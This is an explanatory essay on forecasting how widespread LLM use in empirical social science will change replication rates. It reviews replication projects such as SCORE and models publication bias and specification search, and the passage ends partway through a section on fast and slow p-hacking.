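# Forecasting how widespread LLM use in empirical science affects replication rates

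## What a replication rate measures and what the forecast is about

A replication rate is the share of published findings that hold up when researchers repeat the study on new data. Large projects in the social and behavioural sciences have found a rate of roughly one half. Most of the papers they tested predate large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers now use LLMs to analyse data and write papers, and a few have had them carry out entire studies. Whether this raises or lowers the replication rate depends partly on how the rate is defined.

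### One study, three tests

In an invented study, a psychologist splits 120 students at random into two groups of 60. One group writes for ten minutes about a personal goal, the other about what they did yesterday. Everyone then gets a puzzle with no solution, and the psychologist times how long each student keeps trying. The goal writers last two minutes longer on average, with p = 0.03, and the psychologist publishes a paper concluding that thinking about goals makes people persistent.

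The *effect size* is how big the difference is. Here it is two minutes, or 0.4 standard deviations if students' times have a standard deviation of five minutes. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if a gap at least that large would appear in fewer than 5% of such experiments when the writing task did nothing. Here the figure is 3%. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a real effect. If goal writing truly adds one minute, an experiment with 120 students has a power of about 19%, so about four in five such experiments would miss the effect. The rest would overestimate it, because with so few students only a gap of about 1.8 minutes or more is significant.

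Another researcher runs the psychologist's script on the same data and again gets two minutes and p = 0.03. This is called *reproducibility*. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams who tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The raw-data attempts fell short mostly because the teams could not reconstruct how the data had been cleaned and which participants had been excluded.

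A second analyst keeps the data but leaves out students who gave up within a minute. The gap shrinks to 1.3 minutes and p rises to 0.12. Neither choice is wrong, which is why *robustness*, getting the same conclusion from the same data with other defensible analyses, is a separate test. (When many analysts answer one question from one dataset independently, the exercise is a *many-analyst study*.)

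Then a new team recruits 1,050 new students, the number needed for 90% power to detect an effect half the size of the original. This is in line with the recommendation in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026). The goal writers last half a minute longer (p = 0.11). This is the test of *replicability*, and the finding has failed it by the usual criterion, which requires p < 0.05 in the original direction.

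The claim may still be true. If goal writing adds half a minute, even a study of 1,050 students has only a 37% chance of detecting the effect. More generally, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that a single replication does not prove a claim right or wrong.

These three definitions follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), which clarified terms that had been used inconsistently for years. They describe different properties. In SCORE, a large programme that applied all three tests to social and behavioural research, the Center for Open Science found the results only modestly correlated. An LLM that is excellent at getting old code to run could therefore raise reproducibility considerably without changing replicability.

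### From one study to a whole literature

Readers never see most of the studies that found no significant effect. *Publication bias* means that a significant result is more likely to be published than a null one. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) gives the example of registered antidepressant trials, where 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive and only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative.

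*Specification search* means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting only some of them. Researchers call it p-hacking when the aim is statistical significance. Suppose the psychologist had measured five unrelated outcomes and reported only the best. If the writing task had no effect, the chance that at least one outcome would cross the 5% significance threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. This is the *effective false-positive rate*. Holzmeister and colleagues note that selective reporting can be unintentional.

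What everyone would like to know is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* defines as the proportion of significant findings that are true positives. If a field publishes 1,000 positive findings and 600 describe real effects, its PPV is 60%. Nobody can observe this directly. The replication rate is a stand-in for it, and in the simplest case the two are related like this:

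replication rate = PPV × power of the replications + (1 − PPV) × 0.025

The last number is the 2.5% chance that a false finding "replicates" by luck, with an effect in the same direction as the original. With a PPV of 60% and replications at 90% power, the replication rate is 55%. If power is only 60%, the rate drops to 37%, even though the same share of findings is true.

Replicators have usually chosen a sample size that would let them detect the *original estimate*, which in a small study is often too large by chance. *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (Vu, 2023) shows that under this rule, original studies with 33% power replicate only about half the time, even when replicators aim for 90% power and nobody has p-hacked or hidden results. Any forecast therefore has to specify the power of the future replications, or it will partly be a forecast of how replicators choose their sample sizes.

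### What an LLM does in a study

An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, rewrite paragraphs and write code. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an LLM *agent* as a system with an LLM at its core that interprets instructions, plans steps and uses external tools. An *AI analyst* is an agent that receives a dataset and a question and does the statistical analysis itself. Given the puzzle data, it would open the file, decide which students to exclude, choose a test and report a p-value.

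Three uses of LLMs matter here, and people often lump them together.

- **Polishing text.** The psychologist asks an LLM to fix the grammar. The gap is still two minutes.
- **Helping with code and analysis.** An LLM writes the timing script, cleans the data, or suggests a different outcome to test.
- **Running a whole study.** An agent picks the question, finds data, analyses it and writes the paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a project that generated 1,000 economics papers this way between January and April 2026.

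Other papers divide up LLM use in research in similar ways. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2025) grade systems by autonomy as Tool, Analyst or Scientist. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) surveyed researchers about editing and writing separately from data analysis and data generation. The survey also covered ideas, which fit the list above less neatly. They belong with help on analysis, since a suggested hypothesis changes what a researcher tests and how likely that hypothesis was to be true before the test.

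LLMs can directly change whether a finding is true only when they help with analysis or run whole studies. Using them to polish prose has indirect effects. Fluent writing may help a weak study get past a reviewer, and the time saved may go into writing more papers. So even a high count of papers with LLM-flavoured wording is weak evidence about their results.

### A question that evidence could settle

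"Will AI make science less reliable?" has no answer anyone could check. This version does:

The forecast is about a random sample of quantitative papers published from 2030 to 2032 in established social and behavioural science journals, each with a statistically significant main result. Independent teams repeat one such result per paper on new data, with 90% power to detect half the original effect. The replication rate is the share of these repeats that find p < 0.05 in the original direction. We forecast this rate and how many percentage points higher or lower it is than it would have been without LLMs.

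The sample covers all papers, whether or not their authors used an LLM, because by 2030 the researchers who don't use LLMs may be few and unusual. It includes one result per paper because the replication rate depends on whether papers or claims are weighted equally. Tyner and colleagues found a rate of 49.3% when weighting papers equally and 55.1% when weighting claims equally.

The choice of criterion matters more. If we pool the puzzle study's original data with the replication data, the combined gap is 0.65 minutes with p = 0.025, so a criterion based on the significance of the pooled evidence would count the same replication as a success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with the highest rate coming from pooling. The wording above uses significance in the original direction because past projects did, and their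 results supply the *base rate*, the starting point of the forecast.

Nobody will observe what the replication rate would have been without LLMs, and the old base rate can't stand in for it because research practices are also changing for other reasons. Psychologists in particular have been moving towards preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data) and larger samples, and these changes might account for all of a rise to 58% by 2031. Researchers would have to estimate the rate without LLMs, for instance by comparing fields or journals that adopted them at different speeds.

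They would also need many replications. With two samples of 164 papers each, the size of the Tyner project, the margin of error on the difference in replication rates is about 11 percentage points. Detecting a five-point change with 80% power would require nearly 1,600 papers in each sample.

Average replication rates can be compared between two large samples of findings tested by the same protocol. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, would object to forecasting these averages. They argue that no replication is exact, so the chance of replicating differs across findings and labs, and yes-or-no verdicts carry no information about how much it varies. In their view, an average over such a mixture has no stable scientific meaning. They are right that it cannot separate good findings from bad. But in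 the model they consider closest to real practice, where each experiment yields one verdict, the variance of the average is μ(1 − μ)/m, where μ is the true average and m is the number of experiments, so it shrinks as m grows. If LLMs change the mix of topics that researchers study, the wording above counts that change as part of their effect.

No large project has yet replicated a sample of papers written with LLMs, so every forecast rests on indirect evidence. Some of that evidence becomes outdated quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on newer models and found that 44% had largely disappeared.

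### A lower rate is not always worse

Suppose that without LLMs a field publishes 1,000 positive findings a year, of which 600 are true, and that with LLMs it publishes 3,000, of which 1,500 are true. If replications have 90% power, the replication rate falls from 55% to 46%. The number of true findings more than doubles, but the number of false ones rises from 400 to 1,500. Whether the field is better off depends on how well researchers can tell true findings from false ones.

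In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) simulated two approaches to replication. Labs either replicate every significant result privately before publishing, or publish at once and let the community replicate only what it finds interesting. Both approaches discover about as many true effects of interest, but private replication requires roughly ten extra experiments for every hundred initial studies. This result depends on the community following up on the findings that interest it. A field could also reach a replication rate of nearly 100% by studying only what it already understands, but it would learn almost nothing, as Rubin notes in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, quoting earlier work on replicability.

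The reliability of a field's consensus is also a separate matter. Nissen and colleagues model a community that tests one claim repeatedly and updates its belief with each publication, without correcting for publication bias. In their example, the claim is false, a test wrongly supports it 20% of the time, and negative results are published a tenth as often as positive ones. About 71% of the published tests then support the claim, and the community will probably accept it as fact. If every negative result were published, the share would be 20% and the community would move towards rejecting the claim.

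Vu points out that publishing every null result would not change the replication rate, because the rate counts only findings that were originally significant. If LLMs made null results so easy to write up that researchers published all of them, textbooks would improve, but the replication rate being forecast could stay the same.

### What could move the rate

The evidence has to weigh three possible effects, and they do not all push the same way.

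*Errors become alike.* Suppose an LLM wrote the psychologist's timing script so that the clock starts when the instructions appear, and the goal writers have longer instructions to read. A replication team using the same script will find the same spurious gap and record a success. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that many studies make in the same direction because they use the same tools, data or assumptions. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication can share design flaws and so produce "replicable, but misinterpreted, outcomes". If thousands of labs rely on a handful of models, the replication rate could rise while the PPV falls. This is the one case where the forecast number would be actively misleading.

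*Researchers can more easily produce the results they want.* Trying another analysis used to take an afternoon. An AI analyst can try forty in less time, and the researcher can keep the one that worked. In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, the political scientist Briggs expects more papers with coherent theory and compelling statistics whose findings fit only their own data. Briggs adds that when a study took a year, it was some evidence that the author thought the idea plausible, and a study that takes little effort is much weaker evidence of that. Both changes would lower the replication rate, unless authors or journals use the same tools to report all forty analyses.

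*LLMs make old results easier to check.* A *reanalysis* is a new analysis of a published study's own data, and LLMs can now do these in bulk. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran one workflow over 4,452 published sets of data and code and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Checks before publication can keep bad findings out of the sample. Checks after publication help readers but don't change the replication rate for those papers, except where authors take more care because they expect an audit. A reanalysis tests reproducibility and robustness, whereas replication needs new data, which for most experiments still means recruiting and paying participants. Briggs expects the main exception to be claims based on regularly repeated surveys, which an LLM could retest with each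 new wave at almost no cost.

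## What replication projects have found so far

SCORE is the best source for a base rate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the programme to test whether people or software could predict which findings would replicate. Checking those predictions required many real replications, and Tyner and colleagues published the replication results in *Nature* in April 2026.

### How SCORE tested 274 claims

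The organisers picked 3,900 papers at random from 62 well-known journals, balancing the sample by journal and by year from 2009 to 2018. Every paper had to contain a claim that rested on a positive statistical result. They made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication, but the ones replicated were not a random sample, because research teams signed up for studies they had the skills and money to repeat. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims from 54 journals.

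Each team wrote a plan for its design and analysis. Independent reviewers criticised the plan, as did one of the original authors if any agreed, and the team registered the final version before starting. Teams still had to make judgements. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice assumes something about what the original study claimed.

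With papers weighted equally, 49.3% replicated by the usual criterion (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7%, the equivalent of 16 papers, showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. If all 164 findings had been false, with true effects of exactly zero, chance would have produced only about four such reversals. Some of the reversals probably reflect real differences between the original and replication settings, or biases in the new data. Either could just as easily push a result towards the original claim, so a few of the successful replications may be accidental too.

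Four papers in five also had smaller effects when replicated. The median correlation between the variables in a claim fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that the other explains, so for a typical claim that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Differences between fields were modest. Economics had the lowest replication rate, 42.5%, and education the highest, 63.1%, but education contributed only 13 papers. Business (47.2%), psychology (49.0%), sociology (51.1%) and political science (52.0%) fell in between, and the differences among all six fields could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.76). Psychology made up 24% of the papers in the original sample but 35% of those that teams replicated. Reweighting the fields to their original shares barely changes the overall rate, which becomes 49.8%. Year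 of publication had no significant effect (p = 0.14).

Papers replicated about as often with new data as with existing data, but their effects shrank much more with new data. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and 47.8% replicated. For the other 66, they found existing data that the original authors had not used, and 51.4% replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.28 in the original papers to 0.11 in the replications for the first group, and from 0.13 to 0.10 for the second. Findings from existing datasets therefore seem to be less inflated. This difference may not show in the success rates because the replications that used existing data had less power. An LLM agent running a whole study can download a survey but can't easily recruit participants, so its papers will probably resemble the second group.

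All these rates use one criterion. Of the thirteen that Tyner and colleagues tried, the hardest to pass requires the original estimate to fall inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. Only 28.6% of papers passed it. This criterion treats the original estimate as exact, and a replication can fail it by finding a larger effect as well as a smaller one. The easiest to pass pools the two studies, so it counts the original result as evidence for itself. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) found in *Evaluation of replication success* that with a true effect of zero and a replication of 215 people, pooling produced a significant result up to 73% of the time.

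The same authors found that none of the methods they tested can reliably determine whether a single finding has replicated from one original study and one replication of the usual size. This matters less for forecasting the average replication rate, provided the criterion for replication stays the same.

### Why the right expectation is not 100%

The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original estimate. The chance was lower for smaller effects, so some of the half of findings that failed to replicate may still be true.

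Original estimates are too large on average because most published results are statistically significant. When SCORE's coders extracted every main result from 200 papers, significant or not, 89.6% were significant. Chance helped some of these results reach significance, and that luck doesn't carry over to a new sample. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it would happen even if every researcher were scrupulous.

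Power falls quickly as effects get smaller. By the standard approximation, a study with 99.6% power to detect some effect has about 91% power to detect one that is 71% as large, and only 64% power to detect one half as large. The formula that links the replication rate to the PPV then gives very different answers:

| If real effects are, on average... | Power of a typical SCORE replication | PPV implied by a 49.3% replication rate |
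|---|---|---|
| as large as published | 99.6% | 48% |
| 71% as large | 91% | 53% |
| half as large | 64% | 77% |

The same replication rate is therefore consistent with half the positive findings being false or with fewer than a quarter. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues replicated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and estimated that the real effects in their sample were 71% of the published size. The middle row uses that estimate.

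Van Aert and colleagues combined each original study with its replication for 225 of SCORE's claims, correcting for the fact that the original was significant. With their preferred method, they rejected the hypothesis of no effect for 72.9% of the claims, whereas the replications alone were significant for 58.7%. The combined correlation averaged 0.19, compared with 0.30 in the originals and 0.15 in the replications. This suggests that quite a few failed replications tested small but real effects. It is not conclusive, because the method assumes that the original and the replication measured the same true effect, and an older correction with less power rejected the hypothesis of no effect for only 59.2% of the claims.

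### Testing the same data again

SCORE's other two tests used the original data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and obtained the authors' data for only 144 (24.0%). For another 38, they found the underlying sources and could try to rebuild the dataset. Of the 143 papers they assessed, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% reproduced at least approximately, meaning every statistic was within 15% of the published value and every p-value was within 0.05.

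According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers when authors had shared both data and code, but 11% when the analysts had to reconstruct the data from public sources such as the census. Papers in political science and economics reproduced more often than those in other fields. Miske and colleagues think this could be partly because more journals in those two fields require authors to share data and code.

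For the robustness test, reported in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors took one claim from each of 100 papers and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data for each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect. In the invented puzzle study, where the gap was 0.4 standard deviations, a reanalysis would have to find a gap between 0.35 and 0.45 to come that close. Widening the margin to 0.2 standard deviations raised the share to 57%. More of the reanalyses, 74%, reached the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect.

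A replication usually keeps the main features of the original analysis, so it only partly tests the choices behind that analysis. If leaving out certain participants made a result significant by luck, new data will probably reveal this, but if the exclusion introduces a bias, the replication will have the same bias.

### Earlier projects

SCORE's result surprised few people who had followed earlier projects. The best known of these, the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. Camerer and colleagues replicated laboratory experiments in economics in 2016, two years before their project on studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Errington and colleagues published a similar project on preclinical cancer research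 in 2021.

| Project | What it tested | Replicated | Size of replication effects relative to originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration (2015) | 100 psychology studies from 2008 | 36% | 49% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2016) | 18 economics experiments from 2011–2014 | 61% | 66% |
| Camerer and colleagues (2018) | 21 social science experiments from 2010–2015 | 62% | about 50% |
| Errington and colleagues (2021) | 97 positive effects in cancer biology, mostly from 2010–2012 | 40%, by at least three of five criteria | 15% |
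| Tyner and colleagues (2026) | 164 social and behavioural papers from 2009–2018 | 49% | 42% |

The two projects by Camerer and colleagues found higher replication rates than the rest, but they covered only 18 and 21 studies, so each has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. Their results are compatible with SCORE's 49%, but also with 75%. The Open Science Collaboration's 36% is harder to explain by chance, but it comes from a single field and a single year, before most of psychology's reforms.

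Some fields have had lower replication rates. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, the first large project in that discipline, found that 28% of studies replicated. In *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, Villaseñor and Nax (2026) compared 31 projects and found that replication rates varied widely but had no robust link to field or journal impact. They also found signs that projects selectively report extreme results when they judge success by comparing confidence intervals.

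### Were results improving before LLMs?

Villaseñor and Nax found no overall trend towards better replicability, despite more than a decade of reformers promoting preregistration, larger samples and open data. However, the papers tested so far are mostly too old to show whether these reforms worked. The reports of the Open Science Collaboration and SCORE came out eleven years apart, but the first tested papers from 2008 and the second tested papers from 2009 to 2018. Many of SCORE's papers appeared before the reforms had spread, so neither project could have detected much of their effect.

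Miske and colleagues found that 27.4% of the 62 journals in SCORE required authors to share data in 2018, and 51.6% did by mid-2025. The share that checked reproducibility before publication rose from 3.2% to 19.4%. Papers in journals with such rules were more likely to reproduce, although those journals may also attract more careful authors.

Two studies allow a rough comparison of reproducibility at *Psychological Science* over time. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues, in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (2021), checked 25 of the journal's articles from 2014 and 2015 and could reproduce the target values in 36% of them without the authors' help. All 25 had earned a badge for sharing data, so they should have been among the easier cases. For the journal's articles from 2024 and 2025, the Institute for Replication's report by Brodeur and colleagues found that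 58.2% were fully reproducible when teams began with the final dataset. The apparent improvement is uncertain because the two groups used different standards and, with only 25 articles, the earlier figure could plausibly be anything from 20% to 59%. Some of the newer articles will also have relied on code written with LLMs, so the comparison can't show how much of any change came from the reforms.

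The rest of the report is mixed. Independent teams found a coding error or a reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most problems were minor, but roughly a quarter of all articles had at least one that could have affected the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. Fifty articles, three quarters of the total, included a preregistered study, which would have been remarkable in 2008. However, 42 of them departed from the plan in some way, and 17 of those 42 disclosed none of the departures. Preregistration does little to prevent specification search if researchers can depart from their plans without saying so. More than 90% of the plans named the statistical model and the main outcome, but fewer than half covered data cleaning, where an analyst has many choices.

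In response to problems of this kind, Psychological Science now requires quantitative articles to be computationally reproducible and is seeking volunteers to check them before publication (*Call for Volunteers*). This should make the journal's findings more reproducible, though not necessarily more replicable.

The most direct and most hopeful evidence on recent papers comes from Transparent Replications' *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals*. The project picks recent papers at random and repeats a study from each with new participants. Of its first 12 replications, 10 (83%) succeeded completely or mostly, while psychologists it surveyed had expected 55%. If the true rate were still 49%, the chance of 10 or more successes in 12 would be less than 2%.

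With only twelve papers, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%. For papers with several findings, "for the most part" is also a looser standard than SCORE's. The project found no clear case of p-hacking, but it found errors or imprecise reporting in eight of the twelve papers and judged that seven of the twelve overstated the importance of their results. Psychology may well have improved more at producing findings that replicate than at describing what those findings mean.

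There is much less evidence for other fields. Economics and political science were ahead on sharing data and code, but their SCORE replication rates were not clearly higher than psychology's. This is too little evidence to assume that a figure near 83% applies to the social sciences as a whole.

### Why a 2026 report describes papers from 2009 to 2018

SCORE began in 2019 and, as the Center for Open Science notes, published its main results in 2026. The organisers had to choose the claims, find teams for them, review the designs and wait for the data. *Nature* received the paper in March 2025 and published it 13 months later. By then the newest papers in the sample were more than seven years old and the oldest were about seventeen.

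ChatGPT came out in November 2022, almost four years after the last of the papers SCORE examined, so SCORE is a good baseline for the time before LLMs. If a project on papers published from 2030 to 2032 took as long as SCORE did, it would report in about 2040.

Some projects are faster. Brodeur and colleagues could report on articles from 2025 in September 2026 because reproducing a result needs no new participants, but reproduction also doesn't test the result on new data. Transparent Replications does test recent papers on new data, but only a few at a time. The first replication evidence on papers written with LLMs will probably come from small projects like Transparent Replications, whose margins of error are so wide that they could miss even a ten-point change in the replication rate.

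### Choosing a base rate

SCORE's 49.3% is the closest match to the rate being forecast. It covers the same broad group of fields, weights papers equally and counts a replication as successful if the result is significant in the original direction. The 36% from 2015 describes one field before most of the reforms, and the 61% and 62% come from very small samples. The 74.8% comes from pooling, so it doesn't show what new data would show alone.

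SCORE's replication rate needs adjusting, first for power. The forecast assumes replications with 90% power to detect half the original effect, whereas a typical SCORE replication had about 64%. The size of the adjustment depends on how large the real effects are. If they are as large as published, the extra power adds almost nothing and the rate stays near 50%. If they are 71% of the published size, the rate rises to 54%. If they are half the published size, it rises to 70%, because SCORE would have missed many true findings that the larger replications would detect. These figures make the simplifying assumption that every SCORE replication had the median power. The 54% figure is the most defensible of the three because the 71% is a rough estimate from replication data.

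To estimate the effect of reforms, suppose psychology has moved halfway from SCORE's 49% to the 83% that Transparent Replications found, and that no other field has improved. Psychology makes up about a quarter of the papers, so the overall rate would rise by about four points, to 58%. This estimate could be too low, since economics and political science have also tightened their rules, or too high, since the 83% comes from a small sample and researchers often stray from their preregistered plans.

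The last adjustment would account for SCORE's teams repeating only the studies that were feasible. Nobody knows whether expensive studies replicate better or worse than cheap ones. Researchers running an expensive study may take more care, or may be more reluctant to accept a null result after spending so much. Tyner and colleagues leave the question open, and there is no good reason to move the estimate either way.

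A reasonable base rate for replication of papers from the early 2030s, had LLMs never arrived, is therefore about 58%, though anything from the high 40s to about 70% is plausible. The low end assumes that the reforms achieved little and that real effects are mostly as large as published. The high end assumes either that real effects are about half as large as published or that reform brings much larger gains than anyone has yet demonstrated outside psychology.

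## Models of publication bias, with cheaper analysis added

The base rate of about 58% applies to research done without LLMs. To estimate how much LLMs could change it, a forecaster needs a model of how true and false findings get published. The standard model has four inputs. Replicators control one, the power of the replications, and LLMs could change the other three.

### From hypotheses to a replication rate

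Suppose researchers in a field test 600 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 80% power, so 80 of the true hypotheses produce a significant result. By chance, 5% of the 500 false hypotheses also produce one, which adds 25. The field has 105 positive findings, and 80 of them, or 76%, are true.

In symbols, π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true (here 1/6), w is the power of the original studies (0.8) and a is the effective false-positive rate (0.05). A share πw of all tests end as true positives and a share (1 − π)a as false positives, so

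PPV = πw / (πw + (1 − π)a)

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this argument famous in a 2005 essay claiming that most published research findings are false. The calculation is easier with odds: multiply the starting odds that the hypothesis is true by w/a to get the odds that a positive finding is true. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, calls w/a the leverage of a test. Here the starting odds are 1 to 5 and the leverage is 16, which gives odds of 16 to 5, or 76% as before.

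Independent teams then repeat all 105 studies, with 90% power for true effects. They confirm 72 of the 80 true findings and, by chance, about one of the 25 false ones, so the expected replication rate (R) is 69%.

### Adding specification search

That is 20 points above the 49% that SCORE found, and specification search is one way to close the gap. The calculation that gave a 23% false-positive rate for five unrelated outcomes works for any number m of independent analyses:

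a = 1 − 0.95^m

| Independent analyses (m) | Effective false-positive rate (a) | True positives | False positives | PPV | Replication rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80 | 25 | 76% | 69% |
| 3 | 14% | 80 | 71 | 53% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 80 | 201 | 29% | 27% |

With 14 analyses, a false hypothesis is more likely than not to yield something significant.

Nobody has measured m. The value of 3 is in the table because it reproduces SCORE's replication rate, and other inputs do that equally well. They don't all lead to the same forecast, though, as the last column here shows:

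| Share of hypotheses that are true | Power of original studies | m today | R today | R if m triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 80% | 1 | 49% | 28% |
| 1 in 6 | 28% | 1 | 49% | 27% |
| 1 in 6 | 80% | 3 | 49% | 29% |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 24 | 49% | 42% |

If researchers already search exhaustively, and the replication rate holds up because half their hypotheses are true, more search does limited damage. In the other three rows, it does severe damage. A forecaster can't tell which row is right from the replication rate alone. Pollanen faces the same problem with the 36% replication rate that the Open Science Collaboration found in psychology. A field with 35% power in which one hypothesis in ten is true would produce that figure with no search, but so would other combinations.

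In practice, analyses of one dataset are also correlated, so m is the effective number of independent analyses, not the number run. Forty versions of the puzzle analysis would use the same students and mostly the same outcome. If the forty together have a 14% chance of producing a false positive, m is 3. An AI analyst that runs ten times as many analyses therefore won't multiply m by ten. Moving the outlier cutoff adds little to m, while switching to another outcome, subgroup or dataset adds a lot.

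Holding the number of true positives at 80 makes the replication rates in the first table slightly too low. A researcher who searches will also find support for some true hypotheses that the first analysis missed. Pollanen's model includes this effect and gives a replication rate of 53% at m = 3 and 32% at m = 10.

### How strongly journals and authors filter null results

Vu points out that publishing every null result would not in itself change the replication rate. Selective publication still matters because it gives researchers a reason to search for significant results and inflates the published estimates that replicators use to choose their sample sizes.

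In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2019) model publication bias as a probability of publication that depends on the result. In their running example, a journal publishes every significant result and a tenth of the others. The probability also accounts for null results that researchers never submit, since published data can't distinguish these from results that journals reject.

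Replications can show how strongly publication favors significant results. Suppose each original study and its replication are the same size, and significance doesn't affect which originals are published. Cases where only the original is significant should then be as common as cases where only the replication is, because the two studies differ only in order. If the first kind is 30 times as common among published studies, significant originals must have been 30 times as likely to be published. Andrews and Kasy extended this logic to studies of unequal size and applied it to the 2015 replications of psychology studies and the 2016 replications of economics experiments. They estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. For research on minimum wages and employment, where they had to use a different method, they estimated that significant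 results showing job losses were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) estimate the ratio at about eight for the claims in SCORE's papers, though they warn against reading much into such estimates.

The largest body of evidence comes from political science. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used an LLM to code 101,475 articles published since 2010. Of the 39,820 that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, 18% reported a null result, and 1.7% reported only null results.

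To estimate how many studies should have only null results, Briggs and colleagues assumed that 75% of tested hypotheses are true, which is generous, and that power averages 25%. About 80% of tests should then give null results. If a typical study runs five independent tests, a third of all studies (0.8⁵) should have only null results. For so few of these to appear, such a study must have only about a 4% chance of being published with any of its null results in the abstract. Across a range of assumptions, they concluded that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely to be published as null ones.

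The share of abstracts with only null results barely changed between 2010–2014 (1.8%) and 2020–2024 (1.7%), although reforms such as preregistration and data sharing spread in between. The share is somewhat higher among preregistered studies, at 6.3%, but 93% of them still report a significant result. Journals accept registered reports before the results exist. Briggs and colleagues cite an early comparison in psychology in which 44% of registered reports had significant results, compared with 96% of standard articles.

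### What happens when another analysis costs nothing

Pollanen models a researcher who tries one specification after another and stops at the first significant result. After each null result, the researcher either publishes it, with probability q, or tries again. If q is zero and attempts are unlimited, every hypothesis, true or false, ends in a significant finding. The PPV then falls to π, the share of hypotheses that are true. In the example with 600 hypotheses, the PPV is 17%, and the replication rate happens to be 17% too.

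The result depends heavily on q. With unlimited attempts, the replication rate is 34% if researchers publish a null result one time in ten instead of continuing to search, and 59% if they do so half the time. Pollanen expects most real fields to be in this middle range, with a finite number of attempts and some outlet for null results. Preregistration sets m back to 1 if researchers stick to the plan.

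*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) reaches the same limit from a model written with generative AI in mind, and adds a problem that preregistration can't fix. The problem is leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the analysis before the test. An LLM trained on thousands of papers about a public survey might propose a hypothesis that the survey is already known to support. Testing the hypothesis on that survey then provides very little evidence for it, even with a single preregistered analysis. If one test in ten were contaminated and contaminated tests always came out positive, *a* would be 14.5%, about the same as with three independent analyses. New data would expose these false positives, so leakage lowers the replication rate.

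*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) gives a rule for when researchers will keep searching for a significant result. A researcher who believes there is no real effect has a 5% chance of success with each new attempt, and will make another if the effort it takes is less than 5% of the value of publication, minus a little because null results are sometimes published too. Suppose publication is worth 200 hours of work and significant results are ten times as likely to be published as null ones. Another attempt is then worthwhile if it takes less than nine hours. An AI analyst might need ten minutes. The time each attempt takes would then no longer limit the search, leaving only the researcher's conscience, the risk to their reputation, and the supply of specifications a reviewer would accept.

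### Fast and slow p-hacking

Cai and colleagues' main result, that p-hacking can make published estimates more accurate, seems to contradict all this. They distinguish two kinds. *Fast* p-hacking changes the p-value a lot with each attempt, as when a psychologist discards a failed experiment and runs it again with new students. *Slow* p-hacking changes it a little at a time, for example by moving the cutoff for outliers until p falls below 0.05.

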